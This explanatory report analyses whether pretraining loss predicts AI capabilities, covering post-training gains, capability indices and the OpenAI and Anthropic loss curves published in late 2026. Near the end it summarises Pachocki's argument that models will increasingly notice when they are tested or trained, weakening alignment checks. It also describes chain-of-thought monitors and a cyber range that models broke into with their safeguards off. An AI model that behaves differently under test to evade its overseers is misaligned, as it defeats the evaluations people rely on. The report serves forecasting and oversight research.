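Fine-tuning has the best evidence for predicting an ability before any model shows it, because its forecasts were based on models at or near chance and then confirmed with larger models. But a lead of two to four times the compute may be less than the gap between one generation of models and the next. PassUntil might give a longer lead where small models succeed once in 100,000 attempts, though nobody has shown this for large models. Its forecasts would also be too low for abilities that show accelerated emergence.

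These methods all work poorly for some of the most important abilities. A month-long project that no model has finished may have no solved examples and no easy way to check the result, and repeating it 100,000 times is not feasible. A forecaster can divide the project into shorter steps and measure how well models do each one, but must then assume that the list of steps is complete and that a model able to do each step can also plan the whole project.

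## Allowing for training after pretraining

Post-training can raise a model's scores a great deal, and none of the gain appears in the pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki's proposal. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

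### Equal loss and unequal scores

Kaplan compares the losses of Claude and OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of a capability index, which merges many benchmarks into a single scale. The figures below come from a Chinese press report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
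| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |

Faisal notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) that only losses from the same company are comparable. OpenAI's text comes from its own codebase, according to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The index scores also favour Claude slightly because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

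GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The three Sonnets differ by 10.5 points, and most of the gain came with Claude 3.7, the first of them able to reason at length before answering. A forecast based only on loss would have put GPT-4.5 above o3, but GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower.

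Loss still matters when post-training is similar. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 was a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5, which had the lower loss, scored 10 points higher. Kaplan chose these examples to argue against relying on loss alone, so they probably show the relation between loss and scores at its weakest.

### What the points on a capability index mean

The best-known capability index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It borrows from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b:

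score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three together from a table of models' benchmark scores. The table can have gaps, because two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both.

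The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. How much one point changes a model's result on a test depends on the test's slope. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. By the formula, a rise from 127 to 149 would lift a model from 19% to 57% on WeirdML and from 2% to 68% on ARC-AGI.

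According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points on the index roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. The time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At that rate, 22 points would be about a twentyfold increase, though the rate may not have held since.

Anthropic's version applies the same method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the company's evaluations. Anthropic's scores aren't strictly comparable with Epoch AI's, but they are close for the reasoning models above. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1.

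An index also has the faults of its benchmarks. Developers can train towards the tests, and a model that excels in one field may score low overall. Most benchmarks have answers that a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. The index may therefore exaggerate o3's lead over GPT-4.5 on work such as writing, which a program can't check in this way.

### How post-training raises scores

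In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model makes several attempts at a problem and a program grades each one, for example by running the model's code against tests. Training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. In one common version, each attempt's weight is its reward minus the group's average reward. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has a weight of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

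The base model therefore affects what reinforcement learning can teach. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight. At 1% the chance is 8%, and at 0.1% it is below 1%. Developers can get around this with easier problems, more attempts or worked solutions, but all take effort.

Models can also gain from reasoning longer at run time. When researchers measure loss, the model must predict each token without working anything out first. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens of its own, notice a mistake and try again. In the 20-step task from the discussion of sudden gains, a model that gets 90% of steps right finishes 12% of tasks. If it learned to correct half of its mistakes, it would get 95% of steps right and finish 36% of tasks.

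A scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and feeds the results back to it, can raise scores without any training. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The model solved about 33% of the problems with a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%.

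### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it better at using what it learned in pretraining. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded. The versions trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k was large. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

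Reinforcement learning can make a model far more useful while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. In an invented example with 100 problems, a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems and no chance on the rest. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance on each of 60 problems and no chance on the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 4 on average and the trained model 54. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model solves nearly 80 and the trained model 60.

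Yue and colleagues also found that the base models gave fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that the base models could already produce these solutions. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's answers extended the range of problems it could solve.

One reply is that a model given many attempts can get the right answer by luck. This objection is serious for AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, because 1,024 random guesses per question would get 64% of the questions right on average. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. The trained model then stayed ahead of the base model on AIME at every number of attempts, up to 1,024. But they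 used another language model to judge the reasoning, and its mistakes could affect the comparison.

Another reply is that the reinforcement learning in these comparisons was too short and too narrow. *ProRL* (Nvidia, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however many times it tried, and it gained least on tasks where the starting model was already good. The starting model had already learned from a stronger reasoning model, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning would do to an ordinary base model.

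If reinforcement learning only draws out existing abilities, the base model sets an upper limit on capability. A forecaster could estimate that limit by sampling the base model many times, and loss should predict it reasonably well. Gains from post-training would slow as models approached the limit. If reinforcement learning adds abilities, no measurement of the base model gives an upper limit. According to Faisal, Kaplan thinks loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one.

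Training after pretraining probably does both: short training on one kind of task mostly draws out abilities the model already has, while long, varied training also adds some new ones. The distinction matters less to a forecaster than it might seem. A model that goes from solving a problem once in 1,000 attempts to solving it four times in five has improved in a way that matters in practice, even if it already had the underlying ability. Its pretraining loss is the same whether the later training added the ability or drew it out.

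### How far the base model decides the result

The best large-scale evidence measures base models by pretraining compute rather than loss. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores on six benchmarks for about 7,000 models, most of them post-trained versions of public base models. For each level of compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of post-trained models exceed. This score, roughly the best that current post-training can achieve, followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute.

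They then fitted the curve to older models and checked it on newer ones. On four benchmarks, covering knowledge, science questions and general reasoning, the share of newer models above the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 2%. The curve also held for most of the 2,400 other models they tested, some from as late as March 2026.

The curve failed for mathematics. The table gives their estimates of the best score for a model with 13 billion parameters at the start and end of the period.

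| Benchmark | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems) | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 15% | 52% |

The difference probably arises because post-training improves some tasks more than others. On MMLU-Pro, base models already score close to the best post-trained ones, and larger models keep a clear advantage. On MATH Level 5 and on IFEval, which tests instruction following, base models score far below the best post-trained ones. So a forecast from the base model should be more reliable for tests of knowledge than for mathematics, and an allowance for post-training that suits one kind of task could be badly wrong for the other.

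These results support short-range forecasts better than long-range ones. Zhang and colleagues tested the curve mostly on models released within three months of those used to fit it, and only at levels of compute that the older models covered. Taking compute into account also helped less than one might expect. The share of newer models below the curve differed from its target by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a method that ignored compute. The curve estimates what a very good post-training effort could achieve, so most models fall below it.

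A lower loss can also make post-training harder. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B from different points in pretraining. The base model kept improving with more training, but after instruction tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. They argue that long pretraining makes the parameters more sensitive to change, so fine-tuning does more damage to what the model has learned.

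This effect is a reason for caution in forecasts about small models trained on very large amounts of data. But it is small compared with the gains from reinforcement learning, and it's unclear whether it appears in large models that developers post-train much more heavily.

### Forecasting through measures taken after post-training

Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by using a measure that includes the effects of post-training. Pimpale and colleagues compared two such measures. One was a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers. The other was PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models.

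They tested six methods on 38 models, each time fitting to older models and forecasting the best of the newer ones. Each method started with either training compute or release date, then predicted the benchmark score directly or through one of the two measures. The table gives typical errors in percentage points.

| Starting point | Directly to the score | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
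| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods started from the release date, probably because later models have better algorithms and post-training as well as more compute. Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for their real forecasts because few leading models had published scores on all the benchmarks needed for PC-1. They made these forecasts in early 2025 for January 2026, one for a simple scaffold and another for the best available scaffold.

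On SWE-Bench Verified, the study forecast 54% with the simple scaffold and 87% with the best one. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which was about the highest published score at the end of the year. The forecast for the best scaffold was about 6 points too high, and the forecast for the simple one was much too low. Anthropic had already reported 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, with a scaffold that offered only a command line and a file editor. That scaffold resembles the simple one in the study, although the limits on the length of each attempt may have differed.

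The forecasters had expected a gap of 33 points between simple and elaborate scaffolds, but the actual gap was much smaller. Reinforcement learning probably taught models to do what the elaborate scaffolds had done for them, such as writing tests and retrying after a failure. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that progress might be faster than they forecast because they fitted their curves mostly to models from before the reasoning era. Progress was faster with the simple scaffold. With the best scaffold, a forecast that ignored the shift to reasoning models was slightly too high, perhaps because two errors cancelled.

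They also forecast scores of 55% and 66% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 0.73 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research on which a human expert scores 1. The simple-scaffold forecasts are the least trustworthy, for the same reason as on SWE-Bench Verified.

### Combining a loss forecast with an allowance

A forecaster can treat post-training as a separate term with its own evidence and error. The example below is for a hypothetical Anthropic model with a forecast loss of 0.220, due six months after the company's internal model of November 2026.

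1. Fit scores to loss using only recent models from the same developer, tested in the same way. Six recent Anthropic models, four released (Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2) and two internal (from August and September 2026), have losses from 0.250 to 0.231 and index scores from 169.9 to 181.8. A straight line through them rises by 5.2 points for each reduction of 0.01 in loss, and every model is within 2.5 points of it. The line gives 184.8 for a seventh model, Anthropic's internal model of November, which actually scored 186.3. For the three Sonnets of 2024 and early 2025, the same line gives 157, when their scores were between 130 and 140.5. Older models would therefore have spoiled the fit.

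2. Read off the score at the forecast loss. At 0.220, the line gives about 187. If the loss forecast is off by 0.7%, as in Gadre and colleagues' best case, the score moves by less than a point.

3. Estimate how much post-training will improve before the release, using pairs of models with nearly equal loss. The Sonnets gained 10.5 points in eight months, and OpenAI gained 22 in eleven months between GPT-4o and o3. More recently, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 3.6 points more than Anthropic's internal model of August 2026, which had almost the same loss, so gains of this kind have continued. At the pace of the Sonnets, which come from the same developer as the invented model, six months would bring about 8 points. But the line in the first step already includes some of this progress, because the models with lower loss are mostly also the newer ones. An allowance of 0 to 8 points, centred on 4, avoids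 counting all of it twice.

4. Add the terms and their errors. The forecast is about 191. If the errors are independent, the range is roughly 5 points either way, and most of it comes from the allowance. A better loss forecast would barely narrow it.

5. Convert the result to the task in question. An error of 5 index points could turn a forecast of 50% into 60% on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, or 74% on one with ARC-AGI's. For a task unlike the benchmarks in the index, the forecaster needs scores on that task from existing post-trained models, with both a simple scaffold and the best one available.

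6. Update the forecast as the model takes shape. Once pretraining ends, the measured loss replaces the forecast one. Repeated attempts by the base model then show which tasks it sometimes solves, and so where reinforcement learning can start to work. Early results from reinforcement learning can replace part of the allowance.

The allowance is most likely to be wrong when a developer changes how it trains models after pretraining. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best index score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A forecaster who had estimated the allowance from earlier models would have set it far too low.

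The change may also reach developers at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of notes, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in late 2026 that the pace of OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did only in late 2025. On this reading, both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, but Anthropic got it later. Others attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with its research. If the cause was a new training method, the faster pace might hold steady, as OpenAI's did after 2024. But if AI is speeding up the research, the pace could keep rising, and an allowance based on past pairs of models would be too small.

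## Reading the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published

Outsiders knew little about how the pretraining losses of the leading closed models had changed over time until November 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published a loss curve. Forecasters could then compare the losses with what the same models can do.

### OpenAI's 13 models

Pachocki released OpenAI's figures on 22 November. They cover 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5 from 2022, and OpenAI measured all of them on one fixed set of held-out code from its codebase. OpenAI had tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The published log-perplexities use natural logarithms, as Raschka notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), so they are in nats per token.

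The table gives the main values. The last column is the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gives to the correct next token.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| Models that began to solve open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
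| Range where Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Pachocki says he does not know what the capabilities in the last row will be. He bases the expectation on recent progress.

The loss of OpenAI's models stayed almost flat for a long time, except for GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them nearly three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was far lower by GPT-6.2 Astra. An unreleased internal model has an even lower loss.

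### The break in early 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, joined at the date that gave the best fit. Cotra and Denain report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left the internal model out of the fit, perhaps because it has no release date.

The factor of seven is imprecise. A fit of this kind must estimate a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break from about a dozen points, only some of which come after the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that METR's estimates range from four to ten times depending on how it fits the trend. The earlier slope also averages two quite different periods. The loss fell by about 0.086 in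 the year and a half between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, then by only 0.002 in the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3.

The cause of the break matters more to a forecaster than its exact size. In *gw's Shortform*, a running thread, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its research continued and its computing power grew. It then solved its pretraining problems and applied the accumulated research and computing power all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation. If it is right, the fast decline should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

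Another possibility is that AI systems now speed up the research that lowers the loss. If so, the loss could keep falling this fast or faster. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. The break in OpenAI's curve fits either explanation. A plot of loss against training compute, which Raschka would like to see, would help distinguish them. If the new models lie on the same curve as the old ones, OpenAI mainly used more compute. If they lie well below it, the methods improved, though the plot would not show whether people or AI systems improved them.

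### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, falls from 0.279 for the three Sonnets to 0.231 for one of the latest models. OpenAI's losses are around three times as high, but each company measures loss on its own code, so the gap doesn't show that Claude predicts text better.

Davidmanheim attributes the gap to Anthropic's tokenizer, which cuts text into more tokens per word and so lowers the loss per token, but that can hardly be the whole explanation. If GPT-4o and the Sonnets predicted the same code equally well, Anthropic's tokenizer would have to produce 3.2 times as many tokens as OpenAI's to account for the difference between 0.904 and 0.279. It seems more likely that Anthropic's test code is also easier to predict, or that its models see more of the surrounding code.

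The shapes of the curves are easier to compare than their levels. If two developers differed only in their tokenizers, one curve would be the other multiplied by a constant, and the date of a break and the ratio of the slopes before and after it would be the same in both. Even this comparison is rough, because the developers tested on different code. The two test sets have different entropy floors, and different improvements may lower the loss on each.

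Techkoll reports that METR, in an update to its analysis, found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This gives some support to gw's account, because a developer that never stalled would have less to catch up on. It doesn't rule out help from AI research agents, which could have sped up work at both companies.

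### When the loss might reach 0.70

At METR's earlier rate, a drop of 0.01 takes 0.01/0.022 = 0.45 years, or about five and a half months. At the later rate it takes 0.01/0.156 = 0.064 years, or about 23 days.

Suppose the loss was 0.90 at the start of February 2026, close to the value for GPT-4o and o3. A forecaster who extended the earlier rate would have expected it to reach 0.70 in March 2035. At the later rate, it would have fallen to about 0.77 by the start of December 2026. The table starts from 0.77 and shows when the loss would reach 0.70 at several rates.

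| Rate from December 2026 | Fall per year | Loss reaches 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the earlier rate | 0.22 | March 2027 |
| METR's later rate | 0.156 | May 2027 |
| Four times the earlier rate | 0.088 | September 2027 |
| Average since GPT-3.5 | 0.055 | March 2028 |
| METR's earlier rate | 0.022 | February 2030 |

Someone who accepts gw's account can reasonably use the average since GPT-3.5, because it spreads the catch-up over the years of stalled work.

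The date when the loss reaches 0.70 depends much more on whether the new rate lasts than on exactly when the break happened. If the loss stayed at 0.90 until the break and then fell steadily to 0.77 by December 2026, a break in December 2025 would put 0.70 in June 2027. A break in April 2026 would put it in April 2027, because the fall would have been steeper. Switching between the earlier and later rates moves the date by almost three years.

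These dates also depend on OpenAI continuing to train at the same pace. The Rupture Brief reports that, according to Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the company paused training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026. A line fitted to release dates can't predict such decisions. The dates refer to released models, so an internal model could reach 0.70 earlier, possibly by months.

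### Could the break be a measurement artefact?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suggested that the shape of OpenAI's graph might come from how the company took its measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small.

A small test set mainly makes small differences hard to measure. If the set has 100 files, and the difference between two models' losses has a standard deviation of 0.10 across files, the standard error of the average difference is 0.01. The gap of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 would then be too small to distinguish from chance, and a whole year's progress at the earlier rate would be only about two standard errors. A fall of 0.13 would be 13 standard errors, so chance variation between files is unlikely to explain the break.

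The objection that all the test text is code is harder to dismiss. Ord argued that newer models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code could fall much faster than their loss on other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested this on the base models of 19 open-weight reasoning models, using text from after their knowledge cutoffs. Losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture were strongly correlated with one another, and the choice of text made little difference to how well loss predicted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

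That is useful evidence, but it only partly answers Ord. Ivanov's models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and such large differences in overall quality can alone make the losses correlate, as they did for code and news in Tan and colleagues' results. OpenAI could also have changed its training mixture in early 2026 in a way that no open developer did. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing the same 13 models' losses on news or scientific papers.

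OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, from cl100k in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to o200k in GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the test code into 3% fewer tokens, equally good predictions give a loss per token about 3% higher, so the graph would understate the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Correcting for this would add roughly 0.01 a year to the earlier rate and reduce the factor of seven to about five.

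This change came almost two years before the break, so it can't have caused the break. A second change could have caused it if the newest models used shorter tokens. To lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.77 without better prediction, a new tokenizer would have to split the same code into 17% more tokens. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, but it could remove the doubt by reporting the results in bits per byte.

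The dates on the graph are another source of error. OpenAI plotted released models by release date, and the time between the end of pretraining and release can change. If that gap shrank by six months over ten months of releases, those releases would cover sixteen months of pretraining progress, and the loss would seem to fall 1.6 times as fast as it really did. This could explain a small part of the break.

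Finally, the entropy floor affects the extrapolation more than the break itself. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists an unknown floor among the problems that Pachocki acknowledges. A straight line falling by 0.156 a year from 0.77 would reach zero in under five years, which is impossible for real code, so the decline has to slow eventually. One simple assumption is that the loss above the floor shrinks by the same factor each year. The table applies this to the invented fall from 0.90 in February 2026 to 0.77 in December.

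| Entropy floor | Share of the excess loss removed, February to December | Loss reaches 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 22% | June 2027 |
| 0.60 | 43% | September 2027 |
| 0.68 | 59% | April 2028 |
| 0.70 or higher | At least 65% | Never |

Every row fits the same ten months of data. A high floor would delay the date, but it would also mean OpenAI's models had already removed most of the avoidable error on this text.

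These doubts make the estimate of how much faster the loss is falling less reliable, but they aren't a good reason to think the speedup is imaginary, particularly since Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster on different code.

### The same models on tests of ability

If loss tracks ability, a break in the loss should also appear in test scores. According to Techkoll, METR expected this but found no break at that time in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own METR Capability Index, which is based on its evaluations of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe these abilities as getting harder to measure, so an index might miss some of the gain.

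The mismatch is large. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 below GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's version of the index. In proportion, a fall of 0.13 would be worth about 46 points. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scores 150. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, November 2026) gives GPT-6 Astra 169 and Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, and Epoch AI later reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record. OpenAI's models therefore gained about 24 points from all causes in the fifteen months after GPT-5. Ivanov estimates that open models gain 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss. If OpenAI's models did too, the lower loss would account for only about 15 of the 24 points.

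For OpenAI, the two measures sped up at different times. As nostalgebraist observed, its progress on the index roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when the loss was flat. The loss began to fall quickly in 2026, but the index's trend did not change again. Reinforcement learning explains the 2024 change well. The unchanged trend in 2026 is more puzzling, because better pretraining should have added to the gains from reinforcement learning, unless those gains slowed at the same time.

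In a research note of 5 December, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that uses them well can raise its benchmark scores by writing more, even if its base model has hardly improved. The balance between base model strength and effective use of output tokens has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its notes receive less review than its full reports.

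Results from the testing company Artificial Analysis fit the hypothesis. Its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the company's general Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, while using fewer tokens. On the coding index, Astra scored two points higher with a third of the tokens. A better base model may therefore reach the same answer with less written reasoning, which scores alone would not show. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study that Pachocki helped to supervise, found that lower base-model perplexity improves reasoning without written steps. But reinforcement learning can also train a model to write less, so lower token use alone doesn't show that pretraining was the cause.

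Scores on two tests changed far more than the indices did. One was ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which humans could solve every environment. The best models scored under 1% when it launched in March 2026, as the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3*. In September, OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% for that model. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model with a verified score of 100%, on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

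The other is the hardest cyber range of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that both models took over the network without help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network was hardened and had no planted way in, but the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were active, and a set-up mistake gave the models extra starting access.

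| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | GPT-5: 150 | GPT-6 Astra: 169; GPT-6.2 Astra: about 174 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61 | GPT-6 Astra: 61 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | GPT-5.6 Sol: 65 | GPT-6 Astra: 67 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer), OpenAI's figures | GPT-5.6 Sol: 65.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 72.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Best models in March 2026: under 1% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% |
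| UK institute's hardest cyber range | GPT-5.6 Sol: no successes | GPT-6 Astra: every completed run |

The gain on ARC-AGI-3 is too large for the index to explain. With the slope that Epoch AI estimated for the original ARC-AGI, a rise from 1% to 70% would take about 26 index points. At 14 to 19 points a year, the index would rise only 9 to 13 points in the eight months from March to November. Either scores rise much faster with the index on ARC-AGI-3 than on the original, or the models improved much faster at this kind of task than on the average benchmark.

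The cyber range result is easier to reconcile with gradual progress. A break-in takes many steps, so a much smaller improvement at each step could have raised the success rate from zero to 100%, as in the earlier 20-step example.

### Would the losses have given a warning?

By January 2026, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year. If OpenAI had published each base model's loss as soon as pretraining ended, a forecaster at that point would have seen a nearly flat line and might have wrongly concluded that progress was slow. Nothing in the losses up to then pointed to a jump on ARC-AGI-3 or in hacking.

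The first lower values would also have been hard to interpret. GPT-4.5 had reached 0.876 in February 2025, but o3, released two months later, was back at 0.902. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so it could easily have looked like another exception. A forecaster would have had good reason to suspect a new trend only once a base model scored clearly below 0.876. If OpenAI finished pretraining some months before release, such a score might still have given useful warning before GPT-6 Astra appeared in September. We can't say how early the warning would have come, because OpenAI has not published when it finished pretraining these models.

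The forecaster could have concluded from the loss only that OpenAI's next models would probably be stronger than post-training alone would make them, and that old task forecasts needed revising. The forecaster could not have used the loss to single out ARC-AGI-3 or the cyber range, and might reasonably have expected a large rise on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where GPT-6 Astra made no gain. For the cyber range, the number of steps GPT-5.6 Sol completed before failing would probably have been more informative than its loss.

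Post-training makes it hard to say how much the lower loss contributed to these gains. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the set-up moved GPT-6.2 Astra's score by almost 30 points with no change in pretraining loss. The break in the loss and the two jumps happened in the same year, but OpenAI's post-training and tools were also changing that year.

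OpenAI could separate these causes by giving the base model of GPT-5.2 the same post-training as GPT-6 Astra and testing both on ARC-AGI-3 and the cyber range, with the same set-up and output-token limit. Outsiders can't run this experiment. If the older base model still failed, better pretraining was necessary for the jump, and GPT-6 Astra's pretraining loss would have been a relevant warning. If it succeeded, the new abilities came from post-training, and even a complete record of OpenAI's pretraining losses wouldn't have predicted them.

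## Using loss to set or forecast danger thresholds

A danger threshold is a level of capability, for example in cyberattacks or biology, at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's losses would have given little warning of which abilities were coming, but Pachocki published them to argue that developers should use loss to decide when to stop and check. For this purpose, loss only needs to be a fairly good sign that some dangerous ability may be near, even if it doesn't show which one.

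### Pachocki's proposal

The passage that Davidmanheim quotes from Pachocki's essay contains an argument in four steps.

1. Surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in compression. A measure based on perplexity could therefore be a shared benchmark of general intelligence, however much of the research AI systems do themselves.
2. Further transformative abilities should appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, and developers may not be testing for them.
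3. At the same time, the main current methods of checking a model's alignment will get worse, and models will more often notice when they are in a test or in training.
4. Developers should therefore agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone.

Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and look for signs of misconduct. Once developers reached the milestone, they would set the next limit. Pachocki also wants them to agree on how to test such models, and how to attack one another's safety cases (written arguments that a model is safe to use), before anyone uses the models.

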